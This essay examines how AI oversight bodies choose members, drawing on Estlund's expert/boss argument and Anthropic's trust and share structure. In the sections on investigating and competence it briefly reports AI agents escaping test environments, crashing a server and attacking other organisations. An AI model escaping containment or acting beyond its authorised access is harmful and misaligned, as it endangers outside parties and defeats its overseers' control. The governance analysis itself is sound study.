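# Choosing the people who oversee advanced AI: merit, election, lottery and rotation

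## Four ways to choose overseers, and three tests for judging them

AI oversight bodies are groups that advise on, investigate, appoint or overrule the people who build and deploy advanced AI. Some sit inside companies, as board committees or separate trusts; others belong to governments or to the United Nations. Most are a few years old, and their founders had to decide early how to choose members. A founder can pick members for their expertise, hold an election, draw lots, or limit how long anyone may serve. The choice affects what sort of person oversees AI, how well they do it, and whether anyone can remove them if they do it badly.

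### What oversight bodies do

How much the choice matters depends on the job, and AI oversight bodies do four quite different jobs.

Advising means giving an opinion that nobody has to follow. A 40-member United Nations scientific panel advises governments through an annual report, which the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

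Investigating means finding out what a company did, usually with a legal power to demand answers. In October 2026 the European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

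An appointing body picks the people who rule on AI systems but does not rule on them itself. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) point out in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, now hold a majority on the company's board.

Deciding, or vetoing, is the strongest of these powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this power among the commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled that the committee had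 made two formal requests to delay a model.

One body can hold two of these jobs at once. The Oversight Board (2026), a group of 20 experts who review how Meta treats speech on its platforms, makes binding rulings on individual posts but can only make recommendations on general policy. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and the Board estimates that Meta has adopted roughly three quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. Because a company can ignore a bad recommendation but not a bad binding decision, the people affected by binding decisions have more reason to ask how the deciders were chosen.

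### The four methods

Selection for merit means that someone judges the candidates and picks those best suited to the task. The judge may be an elected official. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, named three professors and a former White House chief digital officer to advise on placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and on an emergency shutoff for their models. In other bodies the sitting members pick the new ones, which is called co-option. A rule to choose the best candidates is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who judges them.

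In an election, a defined group of people votes and the winners take the seats. Defining the group is easy for a town council but much harder for a technology with users in nearly every country. Whoever draws up the voting roll has a good deal of influence over the result.

A lottery, also called sortition, fills seats by random draw. Organisers usually draw from volunteers and often set quotas so that the group resembles the wider population in age, sex or schooling. Citizens' assemblies, in which residents hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, get their members this way. In a qualified lottery, organisers first test candidates for suitability, then draw only from those who pass.

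Rotation means limiting terms and either barring or capping renewal, so that seats pass to new people. A three-year term that a member can renew indefinitely does not count as rotation here.

Merit, election and lottery are ways to choose overseers, while rotation limits how long they serve, so it can be combined with any of the other three. American presidents are elected and must leave after two terms. Trial jurors are drawn at random and leave when the case ends. A company could appoint the best safety engineer it can find to a single six-year term, combining merit with rotation. The usual reason for rotation is to prevent capture, in which overseers come to serve the organisation they are meant to check. Long familiarity with a company may make capture more likely, but it also helps overseers learn where to look, so a term limit that reduces the risk of capture also removes people with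 useful experience.

### Open access

Open access is the degree to which people from any background have a real chance of a seat. A real chance requires more than the absence of a formal bar, an idea that comes from political philosophy.

The weaker ideal is known by the old slogan "careers open to talents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, it requires that anyone may apply for a desirable post, that selectors judge applications on their merits, and that the best-qualified applicant gets the offer. This rules out nepotism but little else, as the philosopher Bernard Williams showed with an imaginary society under a hereditary warrior class. Reformers there open the class to anyone who passes an examination in military prowess. Although the examination is honest, the same families go on filling the class, because only the children of the rich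 are fed well enough to develop the strength to pass.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stronger standard, called fair equality of opportunity. He wrote that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it "should have the same prospects of success regardless of their initial place" in society. Rawls's readers disagree about how much this demands. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter, thinks the principle requires only that everyone have opportunities to develop their talents, and denies that Rawls wanted equal chances for the equally gifted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the more demanding reading, partly because it captures a worry people have about social mobility. That reading is also more useful for oversight bodies.

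Suppose an AI company sets up a safety board with the power to stop a release, and advertises one of its seats worldwide. Applicants pay no fee, need no degree and can be of any nationality. The selectors want someone who can find the flaws in a technical safety evaluation and has stood up to senior executives before. Two of the applicants are equally gifted at mathematics and equally keen to do the work. One studied at a university with a strong machine-learning group, took an unpaid research placement while her parents covered the rent, joined an AI company at 24, and has references from people the selectors know. The other left school at eighteen to support a family, learned statistics at night, and now audits hospital accounts. The selectors read both applications fairly, and the AI researcher easily wins the seat.

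The company has provided careers open to talents but not fair equality of opportunity, since two people with the same talent and willingness had very different prospects because of where they started. The selectors may well be right that the auditor, as she is today, would do the job worse. The unfairness happened twenty years before the interview, and a more careful interview cannot undo it. The company could still pay enough for a person without savings to take the seat, train new members, hire technical staff to support them, and drop any requirement that the task does not need. Williams's reformers could likewise have sent food and fencing teachers to the villages. How far to go is a matter of cost, and there is no obvious point at which opportunity becomes good enough.

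Contacts are harder to classify than training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a law firm that passes over the better lawyer for one whose rich friends will bring in business, and it leaves open whether this violates even the weaker ideal. Similarly, a member who can call a minister or a chief executive is useful to an oversight board, so selectors are tempted to count those contacts as merit and can do so in good faith.

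Actual boards look much like the imaginary one. When OpenAI made its safety committee independent of management in 2024, the members were the head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning department, the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. A more recent appointee is Paul Christiano. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he founded a research organisation on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), worked on testing advanced models for the US government, and before that led alignment research at OpenAI. Very few people could match that record, and a safety committee would understandably want it. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the experience that best qualifies an overseer often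 comes from a job at one of the firms under oversight. Choosing from such a narrow pool raises a problem of fairness and may also help the firms capture their overseers, although an insider's knowledge can also make for a tougher critic.

A lottery gives every entrant the same chance regardless of talent, which is more than Rawls asked for. It conflicts with careers open to talents when selectors could tell good candidates from bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conflict disappears if the candidates are equally qualified or if there is no affordable way to rank them. How often either condition holds in AI oversight depends on what the work requires.

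### Competence

Competence is the ability to do the body's particular task well, including its moral and technical judgements. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how one decision can require both kinds of judgement. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server; the company patched it and resumed such tests three days later. The agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anyone reviewing the decision to resume would need to understand what the agents had done and how good the patch was. They would also need to judge how much risk a company may impose on outsiders who never agreed to it, which a doctorate in machine learning does not teach.

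There may be no single "most qualified" candidate to oversee advanced AI, because the job has several purposes and different people can serve different ones best. For example, a safety committee needs both technical skill and a willingness to confront people, and a brilliant engineer who dislikes confrontation or a stubborn former judge who cannot read code would bring only one of these.

The competence of the whole body matters too, not just that of each member. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's safety committee consists of part-time board members, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is also not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Highly qualified members can still miss a problem if nobody tells them about it, while less specialised members with good staff and a right to see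 documents might catch it. This matters particularly for election and lottery, which do not screen for technical skill and have to make up for that in some other way.

### Accountability

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, so a narrow definition helps. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which is a person or institution that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves parliament to act on it.

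Publishing documents and consulting the public beforehand are common substitutes for accountability, but neither meets this definition. There may be no one whose job is to read the documents and ask questions, and consultation comes too early because accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

Being chosen by someone, answering to them and being removable by them are separate relations that are easy to confuse. A US president nominates Supreme Court justices, subject to the Senate's consent, but cannot then summon them to defend a ruling or dismiss them over it. Only Congress can remove a justice, through impeachment, and it has never done so. Americans defend this arrangement on the ground that judges should be independent, and it is reasonable to want AI overseers to be independent too. Still, knowing that the president appointed them is not enough to know who holds them to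 account.

The relations can also point to different people. OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the directors of the company beneath it and can also remove them, which on paper is strong control. In September 2026, however, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, as Not For Private Gain observed, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly have been removing themselves. (Christiano, who has since joined the nonprofit's board, is only a non-voting observer on the company's.) The Delaware attorney general, who chose none of these directors, is a more independent check. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice takes OpenAI's to be "all of humanity".

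Making overseers easier to remove does not always improve oversight. It depends on who can remove them and on what grounds. If a company can dismiss its overseers at will, they have a reason to go easy on it. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause, meaning misconduct or a similar stated reason, not an unwelcome decision. They would want these protections for a board like their own, but the argument does not depend on their endorsement.

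### Why many of the best cases come from outside AI

AI oversight bodies are too new to show how well these methods work over time. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on AI developers that August. Nobody yet knows what sort of people will hold these seats after five rounds of selection, or whether members will become more lenient towards the companies they oversee.

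Older institutions have been through those rounds. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, let internet users around the world elect some of its directors in 2000. California uses randomly chosen citizens to inspect local government, and ancient Athens rotated most of its public offices among its citizens. The useful cases, inside AI or outside it, are those where a body relied mainly on one method and somebody kept a good record of what happened. Without both, we can't trace a success or failure to how the members were chosen.

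## Why expertise alone does not give authority: Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

Most AI oversight bodies choose their members for what they know. A safety board that understands a model better than anyone else may well make better decisions about it, but whether other people have to follow those decisions is a separate question. It is easy to miss this difference and assume that the members' knowledge gives them the right to decide.

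Epistocracy is rule by those who know more, or a system that gives them extra political power. The idea goes back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern because he thought ordinary people lacked the wisdom for it. The contemporary philosopher David Estlund coined the word, and later critics and defenders of epistocracy tend to start from his objection to it.

### The argument for expert rule

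Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how anyone reached them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. People who know better should, because they know better, have authority over everyone else.

If all three are true, the people who know better should rule.

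Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others. Defenders of democracy have often denied this, saying that politics is only a matter of preference, but he thinks this concedes too much. He needs only a very thin notion of truth: if discrimination against women is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Someone who rejects even that has no grounds to object when a dictator makes an unjust law.

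Estlund also grants that some people know better than others. This requires only that judgement varies, not that anyone is infallible, and nearly everyone already believes that some people's political judgement is much worse than other people's. It is also consistent with the idea that people are equals, since everyone can deserve equal respect even though upbringing and schooling leave them with unequal judgement.

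Estlund supposes that the experts are honest and would do what they know to be right. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, makes the same assumption, but notes that many readers will think corruption is the strongest objection to expert rule. It would be a serious objection to a board of AI experts who hoped to work for the companies they oversee. Setting corruption aside makes Estlund's task harder, but an argument that succeeds against rule by incorruptible experts also applies to ordinary ones.

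What Estlund rejects is the step from knowing better to having authority. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to anyone who takes it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients sensibly defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A brilliant surgeon who operates on someone who has refused does wrong, even if the patient needed the operation. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must rest on something else, and Estlund's claim is that expertise cannot do the job by itself. (Lippert-Rasmussen is not sure that "fallacy" is the right word. An epistocrat who says openly that knowledge confers authority may be making a false claim without reasoning badly.)

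### The acceptability requirement

Estlund replaces that step with a requirement that authority be justifiable to the people under it. Roughly, one person has authority over another only if there is a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" is his word for what Rawls and his followers call "reasonable".

Estlund's favourite illustration supposes that the Catholic Church is right about God and about which laws God wants. If knowing best were enough to confer authority, the Pope would have a right to rule atheists, and the only possible objection to his rule would be that Catholic doctrine is false. That objection seems to miss most of what would be wrong with papal rule. Atheists reasonably doubt the Pope's expertise, and Estlund thinks the Pope therefore has no authority over them, even if their doubt is mistaken.

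Only reasonable objections count. A Nazi will reject any justification that treats people as equals, and Estlund gives that objection no moral weight. The test is whether reasonable people could accept a justification, whether or not they have, so a single reasonable objection can defeat a proposal that nearly everybody likes. Estlund never says exactly what counts as reasonable. He decides case by case, as his argument requires, and has been heavily criticized for this.

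### Why ranking people by their knowledge fails the test

Estlund applies the requirement to what he calls invidious comparisons, which are claims that some citizens judge political matters better than others and should therefore have more power. He thinks no such claim can meet the requirement, because whoever the supposed experts are, some reasonable person could deny that they are experts.

Education is the hardest case for Estlund. John Stuart Mill proposed that nearly everyone should have a vote and that the better educated should have several. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund accepts that a population with more education would probably govern itself more wisely. But it does not follow that the educated part of a population should have extra votes. Educated people may have something else in common that harms their judgement more than their education helps it. Estlund calls this the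 demographic objection.

Estlund aimed this objection at Mill and later at the economist Bryan Caplan, who had suggested giving more votes to college graduates and letting a panel of economists veto legislation. In his reply, *Outsmarting Democracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund asked readers to consider America in the decades before 1949. The need for racial justice was urgent, and an electorate of graduates would have been whiter, more male and more Protestant than the actual one. Graduates might have known more about inflation, but it is far from obvious that they would have done better on race.

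Caplan answered that his research had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied later in the Cato Unbound exchange that people now know to control for those things, but there may be others nobody has thought of yet. He did not claim that there were, because his argument only requires that a reasonable person could suspect it, given the history. Ingham and Wiens have since generalised the worry in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that selecting voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased group.

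AI experts share some obvious traits. Many learned their trade at a handful of companies, and they have chosen to spend their careers on the technology. People who make that choice may value AI more than others do, or fear it more. Either attitude could bias their view of how much risk other people should accept, without making them worse at predicting what a model can do.

### Epistemic proceduralism, and why a coin toss will not do

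Estlund thinks the quality of decisions still matters, even if nobody may rule on the ground that they know best. If fairness were the whole point of democracy, a country could stop holding votes and flip a coin between the options. A coin flip is perfectly fair, since everyone equally has no influence over the result, and it costs much less than an election. Yet it could hardly give a law the authority that a vote gives it. Estlund concludes that people want votes partly because they expect voters to think, and to do at least somewhat better than chance.

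With his own theory, epistemic proceduralism, Estlund tries to respect both points. ("Epistemic" means "relating to knowledge".) In this theory, a decision gets its authority from the procedure that produced it, so it can have authority even when it is wrong. The procedure can confer authority partly because it tends to get things right, and all reasonable people can recognise that it does.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, models the authority of democratic laws on that of jury verdicts. The neighbours of a guilty man acquitted in a properly run trial still have a duty not to punish him privately, and a jailer may not simply free an innocent man whom such a trial has convicted. Verdicts have this force, which random ones would lack, because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials fairly good, though far from perfect, at convicting only the guilty. Similarly, if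 a legislature, after proper debate, taxes someone rather more than is just, that person still has to pay, within limits that Estlund does not try to fix.

For Estlund, democracy only has to be more accurate than chance and the most accurate of the procedures that all reasonable people could accept. He grants that a panel of sages might do better.

Estlund does not base this on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, a majority of a large group will almost certainly pick the right one of two options, provided that members judge independently and each is somewhat more likely than not to be right. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, calculates that once a group has more than 2,633 members, each with a 52% chance of being right, its majority will do better than a single ruler who is right 98% of the time. But Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic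 Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that people who share a prejudice can easily do worse than chance. Adding more such people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Estlund puts his hope in discussion instead. In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he observes that people who talk and think together can do better than chance, and that saying so doesn't require ranking anyone above anyone else. He also takes from Aristotle the point that the best student in a class will score lower on a test than the best several working together. Estlund admits that this doesn't show everyone should have an equal say, because a wise elite could listen to the public discussion and then vote alone. An expert board that consults the public before deciding does much the same.

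It is still not obvious why a procedure that beats chance should bind people who never agreed to it. Estlund answers that refusing consent is sometimes wrong, and that a wrongful refusal can leave a person under an authority just as consent would have. He thinks that if people with no courts devised a decent jury system, it would be wrong to reject its authority, so anyone who did would still be under it. He says that this does not hold for every kind of consent, and he only outlines the argument there. A reader who suspects that her refusal was reasonable will find this hard to accept.

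A coin toss settles a matter without anyone thinking about it, whereas a lottery for office picks the people who will do the thinking, as happens with juries. Estlund's argument therefore does not count against such lotteries, but it does undercut the defence that they give everyone an equal chance of a seat, because a coin toss is fair too. A safety board drawn by lot would need evidence, time and argument before its decisions could have anything like the force of a jury's verdict. Philosophers who want lotteries to replace elections, such as Alexander Guerrero, accordingly argue that the decisions would also be better.

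### Caplan: majorities boss people as well

In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan replied that the boss question applies to majorities too, because they very often want to boss people around. If a majority wants a tariff and a panel of economists blocks it, the panel is mainly stopping the majority from bossing consumers. He also suggested that if it is arrogant to order people about because you know better, it is more arrogant to do so when you don't.

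In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed that majorities boss people, but he had never said that all bosses were illegitimate. He thought that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a good answer, but that "because I know best" is not one. Caplan, also on Cato Unbound, found "because I know best" much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the argument was circular. If "reasonable" means "popular", democracy of course passes the test, but if it does not, Caplan was ready to call the average American's views on economics unreasonable.

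Estlund has a good reply to the charge of circularity. In Cato Unbound's *General Acceptability Doesn’t Presuppose Democracy* (2006), he wrote that his test does not depend on how many people agree, and that experts could in principle have passed it. If the superior political wisdom of economists were beyond reasonable objection, that would justify their rule instead of democracy. His reply is weaker when Caplan asks how wrong a majority may be before it loses its authority. In Cato Unbound's *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (2006), he says that there are limits, that a majority does not exceed them merely by being mistaken, and that it is hard to say where they are.

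Those limits matter for advanced AI. Someone who believes that a release could kill a great many people will say that a majority has no authority to allow it, and Estlund himself remarks that such limits often exist to stop a majority from marching off a cliff. That may be right, but authority would not then pass to whoever recognizes the danger. A legislature can lack the right to permit something without an expert gaining the right to give orders in its place. The expert can still refuse to take part, warn people or go to court, none of which requires authority over anyone.

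### Mulligan and Lippert-Rasmussen: the test would defeat democracy too

Mulligan argues that the demographic objection proves too much. A sound objection to expert rule, he says, must leave at least one plausible form of government acceptable, and this one does not. A person could just as reasonably suspect that the electorate as a whole has some bias that outweighs the benefit of consulting so many people. Estlund would let people reject rule by the educated because of a bias that nobody can name, whereas there is evidence of specific biases among voters. Mulligan cites Caplan's finding that voters tend to underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies suggesting that racial prejudice lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008.

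Estlund anticipated this objection. He accepts that majority rule puts the losing side of each vote under the winning side, and that this needs a justification. But when some people have more votes than others, the same people are permanently under the same other people. This further relation of rule needs its own justification, and if there is none, nobody should stand in that relation.

Mulligan does not think this gives democracy any special standing. Americans already live under federal agencies whose rules carry criminal penalties and whose officials they cannot easily control. He adds that if the worry is about unjustified power, the natural starting point is no government at all, and democracy must be justified from there like any other form of government.

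Estlund seems to be right about permanence. A voter who loses this year can hope to win next time, but a voter who gets half as many votes as a graduate will have that disadvantage on every question until she earns a degree. His critics are more convincing about biases that nobody can name. Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that an objection should not count if the person making it would have to admit that it applies equally to the alternative. Votes must be either equal or unequal, and unknown biases could spoil either arrangement. He also points out that educated people might be less prejudiced, in which case the demographic facts would support Mill's proposal to give them more votes. Almost everyone accepts that adults should have more voting power than children, although adults may well favour Alzheimer's research over kindergartens. So anyone who raises the demographic objection ought to have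 some evidence of the bias. Such evidence is not hard to look for in the case of AI overseers, since their past employers and shareholdings are matters of fact.

Neither critic defends the step from expertise to authority. Mulligan says he has refuted one attempt to rule out epistocracy but has not shown that epistocracy is justified, and he thinks philosophers need a stricter definition of a reasonable objection. Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the step for a practical reason that would hold even if everyone agreed on who the experts were. People may resist an expert's orders but go along with a decision in which they had a say, so a second-best decision that everyone carries out can be better than the best decision if many people ignore the best one. For example, if a panel of scientists set the ideal limit on training AI models, half the world's companies might disregard it, even though they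 would have followed a looser limit that governments had negotiated.

### Viehoff: obeying experts and appointing them

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reaches Estlund's conclusion without using the acceptability requirement. He thinks the best reason for obeying an expert is that doing so makes up for one's own poor judgement. Suppose someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger what to do. She should do as he says because he says it, but obeying him helps only if she is better at telling who is a doctor than at resuscitating people.

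Political rulers claim more than the doctor does. They decide what people must do, all things considered, which takes moral judgement, and good moral judgement is hard for others to recognise. A customer who cannot make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. But to judge someone's record on moral questions, he has to compare it with his own considered opinion, which is what he wanted help with. People with different moral outlooks will therefore choose different experts, while a government needs most of its citizens to obey the same one. They might all agree to obey whoever has some visible sign of wisdom, such as a title. Viehoff expects that ambitious people would then acquire the sign without the wisdom, and that those who obeyed them would have no way of noticing.

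Viehoff's argument depends on how much people actually disagree, so it would not apply in a society that agreed about who its moral experts were. He accepts this and does not expect to see such a society.

Viehoff's distinction between obeying a person because she is an expert and giving an expert an office that people already have reason to obey is more useful for anyone designing an institution. Pilots have to follow whoever is directing air traffic, because otherwise planes would collide. It makes sense to give that job to the most competent controller, and passengers benefit even if they could never have identified her themselves. If a worse candidate gets the job by mistake, pilots must follow his instructions and not hers, because the authority belongs to the office. Expertise is a reason to appoint someone, but Viehoff denies that experts have a right to office or that expertise always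 outweighs other considerations. Where people accept an office partly because they had an equal say in filling it, he suspects that keeping their acceptance should usually take priority over finding a more reliable officeholder. He also advises caution about selection rules meant to last decades, since the virtues an office needs may change. For example, a charter requiring every AI overseer to have trained a large language model could soon be out of date.

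Elections are one way to fill offices with capable people on these terms. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable while avoiding both the demographic objection and the objection from disagreement.

### What makes an AI overseer boss?

Experts can do a great deal in AI oversight without committing the expert/boss fallacy. A member of the UN scientific panel gives advice that governments may ignore, so she claims no authority over them. An elected legislature also avoids the fallacy when it creates an agency, empowers it to block dangerous models, staffs it with engineers and keeps the right to change the law. The engineers' orders bind companies because a body that citizens authorise and can overrule gave the agency that power, not because of the engineers' expertise.

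A company's own safety committee can claim a narrower authority, based on the company's consent. The company agreed to the committee's power, much as a patient agrees to surgery, so it can hardly object when the committee halts a release. But when the committee allows a release, some of the risk falls on outsiders who agreed to nothing. Nobody is ordering those outsiders to do anything, so this is not quite authority in Estlund's sense. Their complaint is closely related, though, because the committee has decided how much danger they will live with and justifies this by its expertise. Anthropic's trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, can likewise cite the company's rules to justify its power over the company, but the public had no part in making those rules.

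The argument most directly counters anyone who claims the right to make binding decisions for everyone else because so few people understand AI. Examples would be a scientist who wants a panel of colleagues to be able to overrule parliaments, or an AI company that says legislators are too ignorant to regulate it and should leave the decisions to its staff.

How much weight a claim to expertise deserves also depends on the question. In Cato Unbound, Estlund separates how to slow inflation, or how to mobilise people for war, from when to do these things. He says economists and other graduates would do better than most people on the technical part, but it is not clear that they would do better on the whole. Much of AI oversight divides in the same way. Security experts can test whether a model can break into a bank's computer system by using a copy of the system. Other specialists can repeat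 the test, and people who cannot follow the method can still see whether the model got in, so there is little room for reasonable objection to letting security experts answer that question.

Whether a company should release such a model depends on how much harm is tolerable, to whom, and in return for what, since the model might help banks find their own weaknesses as well as help thieves. Specialists who agree entirely about the test could still disagree about this, and a nurse who keeps her savings in the bank has as good a claim to an opinion on it as they do.

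Different people can decide the two kinds of question. Viehoff describes citizens who have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease. If they can best fulfil it by following the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have authority over how they do so. Similarly, a legislature could forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and leave specialists to determine which models do.

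In practice the line between them is blurred. Somebody has to decide what counts as substantial help and how sure the testers must be before they clear a model. A test that misses one dangerous model in a hundred might be good enough if the danger is credit-card fraud but much too weak if it is a pandemic. Specialists who choose the error rate are deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if the choice appears only in an appendix on methods, so the people who delegated the testing need to know about it and be able to change it. Some questions that look purely technical are also hard to test, such as whether a future model could escape human control. While specialists disagree about that, a reasonable person can doubt any one of the specialists.

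Estlund's question is just as awkward for overseers chosen in other ways. An elected overseer can justify her authority to the voters by saying that they chose her. But if a company let its registered users elect a safety board, everyone without an account could still ask what made the board their boss. The same problem arises between countries. Estlund's theory is about a state's authority over its own citizens, and no legislature represents everyone an advanced model might harm. Governments can agree on common rules by treaty, but a citizen of a country that stayed out, or of a dictatorship that signed, would have reason to feel that she had no say.

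An overseer drawn by lot can justify her authority as a juror would, by pointing out that a law the public can change set up the lottery, and that she and the others heard the evidence before they decided. Luck alone gives her no more right to decide than a coin toss would. A limited term sets when an overseer's authority ends, but does not justify that authority while it lasts. It partly addresses Estlund's worry about permanent subjection, though how far depends on who succeeds her. If a board's seats pass from one former AI company employee to another, everyone else is still permanently excluded.

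## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust of up to five people, and the trust's main power is to elect most of the company's directors. The trustees may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors for their expertise. The trust is the best-documented case of an AI oversight body that selects its members this way, although its governing agreement was secret for its first three years.

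### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, as Anthropic explained in 2023. The company had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Since the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and to consider candidates. The board wanted people of "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's risks and benefits. It chose:

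- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and became the trust's chair
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center

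The board has not appointed trustees since. Sitting trustees elect new ones, and when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said they do this in consultation with the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 specify that the trustees appoint by majority vote and must give advance notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board.

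Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the company a chance to object before an appointment takes effect. The committee that receives the notice is not independent of management, because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on it. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board. A trust meant to be independent of management has therefore allowed a senior manager to sit on this committee.

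Trustees' terms last one year and are renewable, with no limit on how often, so they do not count as rotation.

### The case for insulating overseers from investors

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from ordinary company law, under which only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them. Directors also often receive part of their pay in shares, and all of this pushes them to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic thinks this is less of a problem for customers, workers and suppliers, who can often bargain for terms that reflect what they gain and lose. Putting stockholders first works badly when the harm falls on people who never made a deal with the company, as when a factory pollutes a river. Economists call such effects externalities, and Anthropic believes that AI's externalities may be larger than any before, ranging from economic disruption to threats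 to humanity as a whole.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But it gives them no incentive to do so, and the public cannot vote them out if they don't. The trust is supposed to supply that incentive. A director chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company can spend more on security, or let a rival launch first, without worrying that investors will replace her. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of everyday business and focus on rarer questions, such as whether its leaders were testing future models carefully for catastrophic risks or rushing to be first to market.

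This is a good argument for taking some power away from investors, but it leaves open who should get that power. The public bears the externalities but has no more say in choosing trustees than in choosing directors. Citing the trustees' wisdom would not settle who should get the power, because that would be Estlund's expert/boss fallacy. Anthropic could more plausibly reply that nobody better was available to do the choosing. A private company can't hold a world election, and government-appointed trustees would bring political pressures of their own. In 2023, Anthropic called the design an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

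### What the trust's special share can do

Anthropic's listing created five classes of common stock, but only one was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The other four exist mainly to determine who votes on what.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
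| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The T, F and E shares carry no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not, and the founders can win all three by themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

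The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but must name one of them as the "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve that choice and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The same applies if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Without that seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each, so the designated director can break a tie between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees are not neutral in such a dispute, since they work for the founders and lose their voting stock if they join a competitor.

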